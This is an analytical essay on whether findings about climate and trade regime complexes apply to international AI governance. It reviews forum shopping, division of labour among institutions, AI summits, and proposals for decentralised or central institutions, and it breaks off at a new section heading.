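# Where lessons from the climate and trade regimes fail for AI

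## Regime complexes and what climate and trade have shown about them

States cooperate on climate change and on trade through many international institutions. For climate, these include a UN convention, a treaty on the ozone layer, development banks, regional carbon markets and small groups of large economies, and none of them is in charge of the rest. Trade has a stronger central institution, the World Trade Organization (WTO), alongside many regional agreements. Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a regime complex. Since about 2004 they have studied why regime complexes form, how well they work and whom they favour.

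International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are now taking shape in a similarly scattered way, and many writers apply the climate and trade research to them. Although this seems reasonable, a conclusion about greenhouse gases may depend on a fact about them that has no match in AI. Judging whether the lessons apply to AI therefore starts with examining the research and what had to be true of climate and trade for the lessons to hold there.

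### What a regime complex is

A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states share on one issue. In the ozone treaty system, for example, members share the principle that certain chemicals harm everyone by thinning the ozone layer, the norm that richer countries phase them out first, rules that set phase-out dates for each chemical, and a procedure for changing those dates at regular meetings of the parties.

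Scholars long studied international regimes one at a time. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor used seeds and plant genes to show why that no longer worked. For centuries anyone could take seeds from another country and breed from them, and lawyers later called plant genes the common heritage of mankind. By the late 1990s most governments treated wild plants as a national resource and let breeders and drug firms claim property rights in what they made from them. Biotechnology had made genes more valuable, and those who stood to gain pressed for ownership.

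The change came about through five sets of institutions: a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders, two accords under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres with large gene banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Different groups negotiated them, and no rule determined which prevailed when they conflicted. Raustiala and Victor called this a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

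Raustiala and Victor expected four things of regime complexes. First, new rules would depend heavily on old ones, since negotiators no longer start from nothing. Second, states would engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give them the outcome they want. Third, rules from separate talks would contradict one another, so diplomats would put much of their work into the boundaries between treaties, for instance by writing "savings clauses" that mark where one agreement ends and another begins. Fourth, where interests were too varied for precise terms, negotiators would write broad ones and leave their meaning to be settled in practice. Raustiala and Victor offered these as conjectures and explored them through a single case that they themselves thought unusually intricate, so the work on climate and trade had to develop them further.

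### Why climate has no single regime

Victor returned to the idea with the political scientist Robert Keohane in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), which sets out a continuum that runs from comprehensive regimes to fragmented collections of institutions with no core and hardly any links. A comprehensive regime is one integrated set of rules for an issue, usually under a single treaty or organisation. Nested regimes, which have a recognisable core and a partial hierarchy, fall between the two ends, as do regime complexes, whose parts are linked without any overall architecture.

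On this account, states build a comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful of them want similar things across a broad issue. A single institution then makes bargaining easier and lets them check on each other, and no rival institution survives. Keohane and Victor give three reasons why this did not happen with climate change.

Their functional reason is that "climate change" covers several different kinds of problem. Limiting emissions is a commons problem because nobody can exclude a free rider from the benefits of a stable climate, so every state is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Research into clean technology is a public good. Reluctant states want compensation before they will join, and poor states need money to adapt. A treaty that dealt with all of this would have to specify in advance how every part connects to the others, which is prohibitively complicated.

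The strategic reason is that once a few states with similar interests form a club that benefits its members, they have little reason to make the concessions a universal treaty would need. But the states that invest most also want to link issues, which keeps the regime from fragmenting completely. For example, a government that seeks deep emissions cuts has to compensate reluctant competitors, and it ties that compensation to emissions trading because private carbon markets can supply far more money than foreign aid.

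The organisational reason is that countries became serious about climate at different times, and the early ones built institutions that suited themselves. The European Union (EU) shaped its own law around binding targets and timetables, and struggled to imagine other approaches even as other countries came to prefer them. Adding a parallel institution was easier for everyone than renegotiating the first.

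Keohane and Victor do not hold that a regime complex beats a comprehensive regime as such. They think a legitimate, adaptive and effective comprehensive regime would probably be better, and that nobody can get one for climate. Their comparison is with the comprehensive regimes that politics allows. Even then a regime complex may perform badly, and they propose six standards for judging one:

- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
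- Effectiveness: the rules suit the problem, states comply to a reasonable degree, and members gain on balance.
- Determinacy: anyone can readily find out what the rules require.
- Sustainability: only a large shock would destroy the arrangement or alter it fundamentally.
- Accountability: states, publics and non-governmental groups can hold actors to standards, judge them and impose sanctions.
- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge, and those who run the institutions answer for them and can revise them.

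The climate complex of 1997 to 2008 did poorly by all six of these standards. Its main treaty left some economic competitors without binding obligations, had no credible way to enforce the ones it did impose, and was very hard to amend.

### The climate complex and the failure at Antalya

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is the oldest and broadest part of the complex. States adopted it in 1992, it took effect in 1994, and it has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries but not for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

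The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced assigned targets with pledge and review, in which each state sets its own commitment and others examine it. Governments had tried the idea in the early years of the climate talks and dropped it. According to Keohane and Victor, no government had worked out how it would operate, and the keenest advocates of emission controls preferred targets and timetables. Keohane and Victor say in a footnote that they disagreed about the merits of pledge and review.

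Much of the complex lies outside the UN convention. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It also covers some potent warming gases and, according to some studies, has limited warming much more than Kyoto did. The World Bank runs carbon and forest funds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science. Clubs of large emitters have come and gone: an Asia-Pacific technology partnership of six countries, a forum of the major economies, and the G20, which agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies.

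Parties to the convention meet every year in a conference of the parties, or COP. The thirty-first, in the Turkish city of Antalya, ended two days late on 22 November 2026 and was the longest ever. Its Turkish and Australian leaders had staked the meeting's success on an overarching political text, the "Antalya pact", which failed because the parties did not reach consensus. Accounts differ on who was to blame. *The Failed U.N. COP31 Deal Reveals a New Reality for Climate Action* (Worland, 2026) describes a standoff between a group led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, which resisted any reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and a bloc of 130 countries, including the EU, which would not sign without one. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) attributes the failure to an EU threat to walk out, and reports that many developing countries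 would have accepted the text despite its faults.

Sources also disagree about whether the talks "collapsed", as Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) puts it. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, argues that they did not, because texts like the pact carry less legal weight than decisions on the formal agenda and have no monitoring attached, and because countries did adopt formal, though weak, decisions on finance and adaptation. This is correct but incomplete. The items that Chatterjee and Kung list as unresolved include the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what national pledges should contain. Both are central to pledge and review, and parties postponed them to the next session.

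Countries also continued to act outside the formal talks. Carbon Brief's *COP30* reports that at the previous conference, in Belém, Brazil, dozens of countries that wanted a plan for leaving fossil fuels had settled for "roadmaps" outside the UN regime. In Antalya, about 80 countries signed up to a target of meeting 35% of final energy use with electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

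### The trade system and its empty appeal court

Trade began much nearer the comprehensive end of the continuum. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 rested on reciprocity, the exchange of one tariff cut for another, and on most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a member that lowers a tariff for one member lowers it for all. Keohane and Victor think states kept putting effort into a single regime because it gave them direct, visible gains. The WTO, which took over the GATT in 1995, added compulsory dispute settlement. A panel hears a complaint, a seven-member Appellate Body hears appeals, and a state that wins may eventually retaliate with tariffs.

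Regional agreements have since multiplied. By 2010 Keohane and Victor considered the integrated phase of the trade system to have ended about a decade earlier. A larger change came when the United States blocked members from filling vacancies on the Appellate Body. The EU's diplomatic service, in its *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*, dates the loss of guaranteed binding settlement to 11 December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the dispute unresolved. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States did this in February 2026, when it appealed a ruling against some of its clean-energy tax credits.

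On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the empty seats on its Appellate Body. The United States again refused, arguing that the body had for years created obligations members never agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, and the United States objected. Some members have formed a small club within the WTO by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead.

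Negotiations have stalled too. According to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026), its head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members on 30 November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. The trade scholar Robert Wolfe, in Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026), warns that costs and uncertainty will rise for everyone if trade breaks up into many small agreements. Trade is therefore losing the kind of strong, comprehensive regime that climate never had.

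Six findings from this research recur in writing about AI. The evidence for them is uneven, and each depends on conditions in the original case.

### Finding 1: Complexes form and last where powerful states' interests diverge

Keohane and Victor explain regime complexes mainly by differences in what states want, and the contrast between climate and trade gives this some support. As long as the leading trading states gained in similar ways from lower tariffs, they kept a single regime. Europe, the United States, the oil exporters and the large developing countries wanted different things on climate from the start, and no single regime with real obligations ever took hold. The vote in Antalya, if it counts as a vote, fits the same pattern.

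The claim risks being circular, because an observer who sees many institutions can always infer that interests differed. It is informative only where the differences are visible in advance, as they are between a country that depends on oil exports and a low-lying island state.

A regime complex forms only when several states are strong enough to block a common regime or do without it, and their interests differ across the whole issue rather than over a single clause. It lasts only if existing institutions are hard to replace, so that states add new ones beside them.

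### Finding 2: Narrow, loosely linked institutions are flexible across issues and adaptable over time

Keohane and Victor use "flexibility" to mean that rules can differ from one problem to the next, and that states can join some agreements and not others. They use "adaptability" to mean that one part of a regime complex can change even if the others have not.

They argue largely from the failures of the Kyoto system. Its Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries earn credits by paying for cuts in poor ones. Studies suggested that perhaps two thirds or more of the credits represented no real reduction in emissions, yet reform inside the UN process proved very difficult, and many parties pressed for more credits instead of better ones. Kazakhstan spent over a decade asking to join the group of countries with binding targets so it could trade in carbon markets, but procedural obstacles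 kept it out. Meanwhile, the World Bank was organising a large fund against deforestation as UN talks on the subject stalled, and the EU built its carbon market in rounds, adjusting the rules each time.

These are illustrations chosen by authors who were making a case. Being more adaptable than Kyoto is a low bar, and nobody has compared the regime complex with a better comprehensive regime. Keohane and Victor also warn that the parts of a complex may conflict to the point of deadlock, and that states may shop for the laxest rules until standards fall everywhere. In the published version of their paper, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), they add that there is "little reason for optimism" that the emerging complex will cut emissions fast enough to hold warming to two degrees.

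The finding holds only if the problem can be divided into parts that separate bodies can handle, and if those bodies are connected enough to avoid working against each other. The alternative must also be a rigid or weak comprehensive regime, because the advantage is only relative to such a regime. The process also needs time, because Keohane and Victor imagine many institutions being tried, compared and winnowed by experience, and a treaty alone can take years to negotiate. Climate change unfolds over decades, which has left barely enough time for this.

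### Finding 3: States shop among forums, and this tends to favour the powerful

Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) introduces a set of studies on how regime complexes affect politics and distinguishes three strategies. In forum shopping, a state picks the venue most likely to decide a particular matter in its favor; some governments have chosen election monitors this way. In regime shifting, a state tries to change the rules themselves. In strategic inconsistency, a state deliberately creates a contradictory rule in a parallel body so that it can choose which rule to follow.

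In a 2007 *Stanford Law Review* article, Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs gave two reasons why regime complexes might help powerful states. First, having many narrow agreements instead of one broad one makes it hard for weaker states to trade support across issues and build coalitions. Second, when a forum begins to respond to weaker states, a powerful state can move the subject elsewhere. Daniel Drezner, in the final piece of the collection that Alter and Meunier introduce, likewise concludes that complexity may well benefit the powerful more than others.

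Alter and Meunier are more guarded, and their cases support their caution, since regime shifting helped the weaker side in one and hurt it in the other. Developing countries that had lost out at the WTO over drug patents took the question to the World Health Organization and other bodies, obtained statements about public health, and brought these back to the WTO to argue for exceptions. In the other case, European states weakened their duties under refugee law by setting up separate forums on migration, where a person fleeing persecution could be recast as an economic migrant.

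Unified institutions also favour the powerful. One member has kept the WTO's appeal court empty against the wishes of 132 others. Case studies of regime complexes alone cannot show that complexes make inequality worse, because that requires comparing them with a single body in which the same states would also have been strong. The finding that complexes favour the powerful is therefore best read as a tendency.

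Forum shopping requires that more than one forum has a plausible claim to the same question, that no rule ranks the forums, and that a decision in one of them is worth having. It favours powerful states only if states also differ in how easily they can move between forums. A large state has enough diplomats for every forum and can credibly threaten to walk out of any of them.

### Finding 4: Overlapping bodies can settle into a division of labour

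Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in 2014 that institutions which compete to govern the same issues, and which share many members, can adapt to one another until each specialises. Member states have a motive to bring this about, because contradictory rules harm them.

Parts of the climate complex look like this. The IPCC supplies assessments and reporting methods at the UN convention's request. The World Bank and other bodies manage the money that pays for developing countries' participation. In 2010 Keohane and Victor reported that some governments were exploring the Montreal Protocol as a way to control more of the industrial gases that warm the planet. In 2016 its parties agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a large group of these gases. Keohane and Victor recommend a similar role for the UN convention itself, as an umbrella that handles universal tasks such as reporting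 and leaves deep commitments to smaller groups.

In European defence, by contrast, Britain wanted NATO, the transatlantic military alliance, to come first, while France wanted priority for the EU's own defence policy. Alter and Meunier summarise a study by Stephanie Hofmann, which found that this disagreement led to vaguer policy in both institutions and to delay and confusion in the field. They conclude more generally that states with similar preferences clear up overlapping rules, while states with different preferences would rather leave the ambiguity in place.

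The finding therefore applies only where the bodies have many members in common, dealings repeat over years, and the members at least agree that they want the overlap sorted out. This is in slight tension with Finding 1. If complexes form because powerful states disagree, the agreement needed for a division of labour will often be missing, and it should appear first in technical work, where less is at stake.

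### Finding 5: The strongest institution constrains the others

The usual example is trade law's effect on environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, agreed before the WTO existed, bars its members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed two years after the WTO opened, contains no such measure. Robyn Eckersley argued in a 2004 article that the prospect of a WTO challenge had discouraged the use of trade restrictions in environmental agreements. The UN climate convention says that climate measures should not be an arbitrary or disguised restriction on trade, in wording close to the GATT's.

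The Kyoto Protocol may have omitted trade sanctions for other reasons, since a treaty that the United States would not ratify could hardly have threatened it with them. The design of climate measures is better evidence. A border tax adjustment, which is a charge on imports from countries with weaker carbon controls, is one way to stop those countries from free riding. When Keohane and Victor discuss such charges, they immediately ask what the WTO would permit. Drawing on a report by the WTO and the UN Environment Programme, they set out three tests: the charge must be closely connected to climate policy, it must apply without discrimination, and the authorities must follow due process. They advise climate clubs to write rules that meet these tests.

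This finding depends on one institution having stronger enforcement than the others. A WTO member that lost a case could face retaliation, while a state that missed its Kyoto target faced nothing comparable. The stronger institution's rules must also cover subjects that the weaker ones govern, as trade rules cover almost any environmental measure that imposes a cost at the border. And states must not be able to avoid those rules easily, for instance by invoking trade law's national security exception.

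The first condition has been weakening since 2019. Some of the old deference to trade rules remains. The 2025 decision at Belém reaffirmed that climate measures should not restrict trade arbitrarily, as OGN News reported, and Brazil still takes its complaints to the WTO. But the Belém conference also set up three yearly dialogues on trade within the climate talks, after developing countries objected to the EU's carbon charge on imports. Wuppertal Institut's *COP30 Report* expects climate conferences to take on more of the WTO's role as the WTO declines. If they do, the climate and trade regimes may start to constrain each other.

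### Finding 6: Partial and voluntary commitments still add up

Emissions cuts by some countries can limit warming even if others do nothing. Warming depends on the total quantity of greenhouse gas that all countries emit, and a tonne has the same effect whoever emits it. Suppose ten countries emit 10 units each and four of them cut their emissions by half. The total falls from 100 to 80 if the other six don't change theirs. If factories move to those six, emissions there may rise, but the total still falls as long as the rise is smaller than the cut. Countries can also compare and add up their efforts, because they can measure the different gases in a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

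That shows that partial cuts would count. Whether states make them is a separate matter, and Keohane and Victor describe four situations in which they are likely to:

- The first to act gains most, as when a firm expects large profits from a new clean technology.
- Acting brings local benefits as well. Cutting soot slows warming and also clears the air at home.
- Members can shut outsiders out of something valuable. Compliance with rules against oil pollution from ships rose sharply once non-compliant ships could lose access to major ports.
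- A few states can watch each other and answer in kind, as in the treaty on fur seals in the North Pacific.

The record is mixed. The ozone treaty prevented a large amount of warming, although that was not its purpose, and cheap substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals helped. In the carbon market of the north-eastern American states, prices were at first too low to change behaviour much, and many Kyoto credits represented no reduction in emissions. Some advocates of the regime complex doubt that its partial efforts will be enough. Those efforts can add up to some progress and still fall short of the goal.

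This finding has the most demanding conditions of the six. The harm must grow with the total, so that each reduction adds some safety. Non-members must not be able to cancel what members achieve. Contributions must be countable. The harm must also build slowly enough for states to strengthen weak early pledges.

### The test for an analogy

A finding about climate or trade carries over to AI only if the conditions it depends on also hold for AI. Objections to applying a finding must meet the same test. AI differs from climate and trade in many ways, but most of the differences do not affect those conditions. A difference counts as a disanalogy here only if it is real, it removes a condition the finding depends on, and closer inspection does not show that climate or trade shares the feature.

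Keohane and Victor come close to applying this test within climate policy itself. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. Too few states act to cut emissions, whereas one state, or a few, could too easily reflect sunlight on their own, and the others would have to prevent it. Finding 6 holds for emissions but fails for reflecting sunlight, even though the atmosphere and the governments are the same, because a promise of restraint from nine states out of ten achieves little if the tenth goes ahead alone. If a single developer's AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself, AI would be like the sunlight case in this respect, and Finding 6 would fail for it too.

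## The case for building AI governance as a regime complex

In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligent AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Within a year the search for a single agency had lost momentum, and some specialists were arguing for an arrangement closer to the climate regime complex, in which many bodies each have their own members and tasks.

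People who take this position tend to conflate the claim that nothing more unified is politically possible with the claim that a regime complex would control the risks of AI well enough. One can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second, as Keohane and Victor did for climate change.

### Four functions and three reasons

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, made the fullest version of the case. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, begin with four functions that international institutions for AI should perform:

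- Scientific understanding: giving governments a shared and current account of what AI can do, much as the IPCC does for climate.
- Standards: agreeing on norms for developing and using AI, bringing national rules closer together, and eventually checking whether states and companies comply.
- Benefit sharing: helping poorer countries get computing power, data, models and training.
- Collective security: deterring destabilising uses of AI, slowing an arms race, and preparing for dangers from AI itself.

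Klein and Patrick give three reasons why a decentralised design suits this agenda. One is that the functions have to advance at the same time and call for different skills. For standards, they would rather make existing organisations competent in AI than create the UN agency that people often propose. The World Health Organization would deal with AI in medicine and the IAEA with AI in nuclear power. The proposed agency would resemble those for civil aviation and shipping, but each of those oversees one industry, and AI is entering nearly all of them.

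Another advantage of a regime complex is that membership can vary with the subject. Klein and Patrick's best example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It wrote standards and began to list the countries that fell short. Private banks then reduced their dealings with the listed countries, which gave an informal club influence over states that had never joined it. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar club could rate countries on their AI rules and so discourage companies from operating where standards are low. This would work only if AI companies and their investors lost something by ignoring a bad rating, as banks do.

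The remaining reason Klein and Patrick give for a regime complex is speed. Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and in their view will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. A regime complex can start with declarations and voluntary codes, which existing organisations can gradually build into their work.

Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex has two drawbacks. First, because nobody is in charge, efforts may leave gaps, duplicate one another or conflict, and governments are harder to hold to account. Second, states that dislike one body can turn to another or create a competing one, and the United States and China are especially likely to do so. They would reduce the first problem by negotiating shared principles early, and the second by including rival states in some of the talks, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 AI safety summit.

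They also rank the functions by difficulty. An authoritative scientific body should come first because the work is fairly technical. Standards will take longer because open and closed societies want different things. Benefit sharing will be fraught, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Collective security is the hardest, and they expect states to begin with voluntary measures such as codes of conduct, export controls and information-sharing arrangements.

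For the danger of extinction, they suggest an early-warning effort like asteroid tracking, because even a small probability of catastrophe would justify some insurance. That seems sensible, but if AI could cause a catastrophe, guarding against one would be the regime's most important function, and the design offers less for it than for any other.

### Strengthening the complex that exists

Klein and Patrick expect a regime complex to emerge. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argue in *Global AI governance* that a weak one already exists, with many centres and some links between them. For instance, the G7's work on AI drew on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Otherwise, the bodies mostly work in isolation. Roberts and colleagues do not think this isolation always matters, because AI presents a set of loosely connected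 problems. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have little need to coordinate with engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses.

Working in isolation does harm when several bodies address the same question, as they have with ethical principles. All members of the G20 support "fairness" in AI, yet the EU applies the principle by restricting facial recognition, while China permits systems that identify people's ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter of the members had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and the rest faced no consequences. This is a problem for Klein and Patrick's first remedy, since states have agreed on shared principles mainly because the principles left so much open.

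Roberts and colleagues compare creating new central institutions for AI governance with improving the capacities of existing ones and the coordination between them. They judge each approach by whether it helps states coordinate to their mutual benefit and whether it makes decisions democratically.

A central agency like the IAEA would reduce friction between existing institutions, but it would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing, and its mandate might not keep up with the technology. The IAEA had the advantage, which an AI agency would lack, that governments agreed nuclear weapons threatened human existence. Yet it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, eleven years after its founding. A few smaller new bodies would be more realistic but might fragment the field further. A central agency and a regime complex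 are more evenly matched on democratic procedure. A UN body would have a mandate from all member states, while a regime complex lets more kinds of people contribute but favours those who can afford to attend many forums.

Roberts and colleagues therefore prefer to strengthen existing institutions. These would align their targets, share information, form partnerships and set up ways to resolve conflicts between their rules. Because no one has authority over them all, the first priority is a trusted expert body whose findings they could use to coordinate. The OECD could fill this role for a while. Since some countries would see it as a European club, the G20 could delegate particular projects to it, as it has done on international tax.

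Roberts and colleagues use climate as their main precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments stopped relying on a central bargain and encouraged cities, companies and regional authorities to act as well. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies have gone back on climate pledges, though they cite research which found that the boldest pledges were also the most credible. They also acknowledge that AI involves more rivalry between states and more disagreement over values, but still conclude that incremental work in many places is more likely to succeed than central bargaining alone.

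The climate record supports that conclusion only in comparison with central bargaining that had already failed. The argument about feasibility also has a gap. The weak complex is feasible, since it exists, but the strong one would require rival governments to align their goals and settle conflicts between their rules. Roberts and colleagues give rivalry between governments as one of their main reasons for ruling out a central agency. A strong complex would require less of them than a central agency would, because they could cooperate in one forum while talks in another stalled. But how much less is uncertain, and the existence of today's complex does not settle it.

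### Accepting fragmentation and using it

Others, such as Adrien Abecassis, a French diplomat and former presidential adviser, would stop trying to bring countries' rules together. In *Global Governance of Digital Economy* (2024), he argues that governments should "forgo convergence and organise coexistence". Economic rivals fear losing their position if they share too much, security services distrust one another, and societies legitimately differ over matters such as privacy and surveillance. The EU will not persuade China to adopt its own surveillance rules, or the United States to adopt its limits on speech. Rules should therefore accommodate these differences and address cross-border effects such as cyberattacks.

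Abecassis expects AI agreements to grow as trade agreements did. Pairs or regional groups of like-minded countries would sign pacts on data, technology and ethical standards, and successful pacts would attract new members. He borrows this from the economist Richard Baldwin's "domino" theory of trade, in which exporters outside a trading bloc lose sales to competitors inside it, so they press their governments to join. The theory carries over to AI pacts that give members something outsiders lack, such as easier access to data or chips. It is much less clear why a country would hurry to join a pact that only imposed safety duties.

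Even Abecassis keeps three functions at the global level: a shared assessment of AI's progress and risks, fair access, and the reduction of safety risks. These functions are close to Klein and Patrick's list. This suggests that the two positions differ less over which tasks need a common approach than over how much agreement to seek on other issues.

The argument gained ground in 2025 and 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes 2025 as the year when hope for coherent global rules gave way to a patchwork of national ones. On this view, the rules that matter will develop where banks, hospitals and city governments use AI, and companies that learn to work under many sets of rules will do well. The article explicitly limits itself to the adoption of AI, leaving out chips and data centres, and it is persuasive within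 that scope. For example, patients elsewhere are not much worse off if France and Japan regulate a diagnostic tool differently.

A more ambitious version of the case is that variety is useful in itself. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) traces this idea to a 2020 study by Cihon and others, who found that fragmentation has real drawbacks but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt. Matthijs Maas, who worked on that study, develops the idea in a 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of the book, Chesterman finds its account of institutions learning from one another interesting but rather optimistic at a time when international law itself has lost so much standing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that a network may suit AI better than a hierarchy, citing Elinor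 Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared water and fisheries without a single authority.

Regulatory variety is a drawback when the harm crosses borders. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* gives the example of one country that requires strict stress tests for advanced models while another has lax rules. Companies that avoid the tests then gain a competitive advantage. The patchwork also favours large companies, which can pay lawyers to handle dozens of regulatory systems.

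### What AI summits could borrow from the climate conferences

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, when 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England. Meetings followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *People, Planet, Progress*, a post on the OECD's AI site, calls the series the "COP of AI", after the yearly climate conferences. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws lessons from the climate treaties for a binding AI agreement.

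The most developed comparison comes from Jared Perlo, who works on AI policy rather than climate. In *After Paris* (2025), he admires the early climate conferences because governments acted before the science was settled. At the first, in Berlin in 1995, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, urged countries to look for common ground. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997, four years before Perlo sees very strong scientific agreement that humans were responsible for warming. Experts also disagree about AI's dangers, and Perlo concludes that governments should draft agreements now to have a text ready if severe risks emerge.

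Perlo also treats the climate conferences as a warning. Kyoto's negotiators misjudged whether American politicians would ratify a treaty that didn't require China to cut emissions, and it took 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Acting early gave governments a forum and a treaty, but not the necessary cuts. Perlo wants the next AI summits to include serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements, which is much more than most advocates of a regime complex expect.

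A researcher on energy and climate policy, writing in the magazine Resources in 2026, applies a related argument from climate economics to AI. In 2014 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even an unlikely climate catastrophe justifies strong policy, because the damage could be so large. The researcher says that harm from AI could likewise be irreversible, and that the worst AI risks may be only years away, while the greatest climate risks are decades or more away. This is a reason to act soon, but it isn't a reason to prefer many institutions to one, and the article mainly asks the US Congress to pass laws.

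The worry about irreversibility extends to lock-in, where early choices become very hard to undo. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know more, it has become hard to control. That favours early rules. But rules can also lock in, as the EU's attachment to targets and timetables showed in climate policy. Early rules for AI should therefore be easy to revise, which is a point in favour of separate agreements that states can change one at a time.

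Regular meetings are the easiest practice to borrow from the climate and trade regimes. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, credits the early AI summits' achievements partly to their regular schedule, format and ability to obtain concrete commitments. At Seoul in 2024, for example, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed a set of safety commitments.

But the climate conferences rest on a treaty, with fixed parties and a permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (January 2025) notes that the host of an AI summit has usually decided who takes part, and that the main topic has followed the host's priorities. In an update to that memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) report that the series has named hosts through 2028 but still has only an improvised secretariat. They call for a more durable one, coordinated agendas, technical meetings, and two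 participation tracks, so that wide attendance does not crowd out sustained work on the most advanced systems.

Expectations for the large AI summits have fallen. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's declaration. In the week of the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the summit would make little progress on international governance and that smaller and regional gatherings had better prospects. If that is right, the summits may do the most good as one part of a regime complex rather than as its centre, the role the climate conferences came to play in climate governance.

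### Possible and good enough

Abecassis argues almost entirely from feasibility. He says coexistence falls short of the ideal but comes as close to it as present conditions allow. Klein and Patrick also argue from feasibility, and add that a decentralised design suits AI's many uses. Roberts and colleagues call a stronger complex both more desirable and more realistic than new central institutions, but say it is "no panacea". All three consider a regime complex the best available option, which leaves open whether it would be good enough.

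The feasibility claim needs evidence that the powerful states would refuse a more unified regime, and there is a fair amount of it. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, reports that at a UN summit in 2024 there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new institution. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, has said that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*.

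But this is evidence about the present. Chesterman points out that the League of Nations and the UN each came out of a world war, and that governments can move fast, as they did on the ozone layer. He also describes a shift in Washington in 2026, when worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. A feasibility claim about AI should therefore come with a date, and its defenders need some reason to think that governments would keep refusing after a serious shock.

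The sufficiency claim has fewer open defenders. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) comes closest, arguing that treaties, standards bodies and other agreements can achieve "sufficient coordination on existential risks" without uniform rules everywhere. Several centres of authority also provide backup if one fails. Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement among China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop advanced AI. They do not use this point to defend the sufficiency claim, but it supports it. A regime complex could leave the most dangerous systems to such a small group and let everyone else's rules differ.

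That is probably the best case for sufficiency, but it needs evidence that the few states concerned would agree, that they and their companies would comply, and that nobody outside the agreement could build an equally dangerous system. Evidence that regime complexes form easily, or that they suit ordinary commercial uses of AI, does not support it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea of a regime complex describes commercial AI reasonably well but fails for the most strategically important systems.

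*The Digital Gorilla* bases its model on American federalism, in which states try different policies under a national government that can override a state that endangers the others. A regime complex, by definition, has no body with that power.

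## The case that AI needs a different model

The lack of a body that can overrule states hardly matters for most uses of AI, but critics of the regime complex think it matters a great deal for the most capable systems. Some argue that a race to build such systems lacks the features that make climate cooperation easier over time. Others want a treaty or an agency with the power to halt dangerous projects. The most pessimistic expect no lasting rules of any design until a disaster changes governments' minds.

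### Why a race to advanced AI might not get easier to stop

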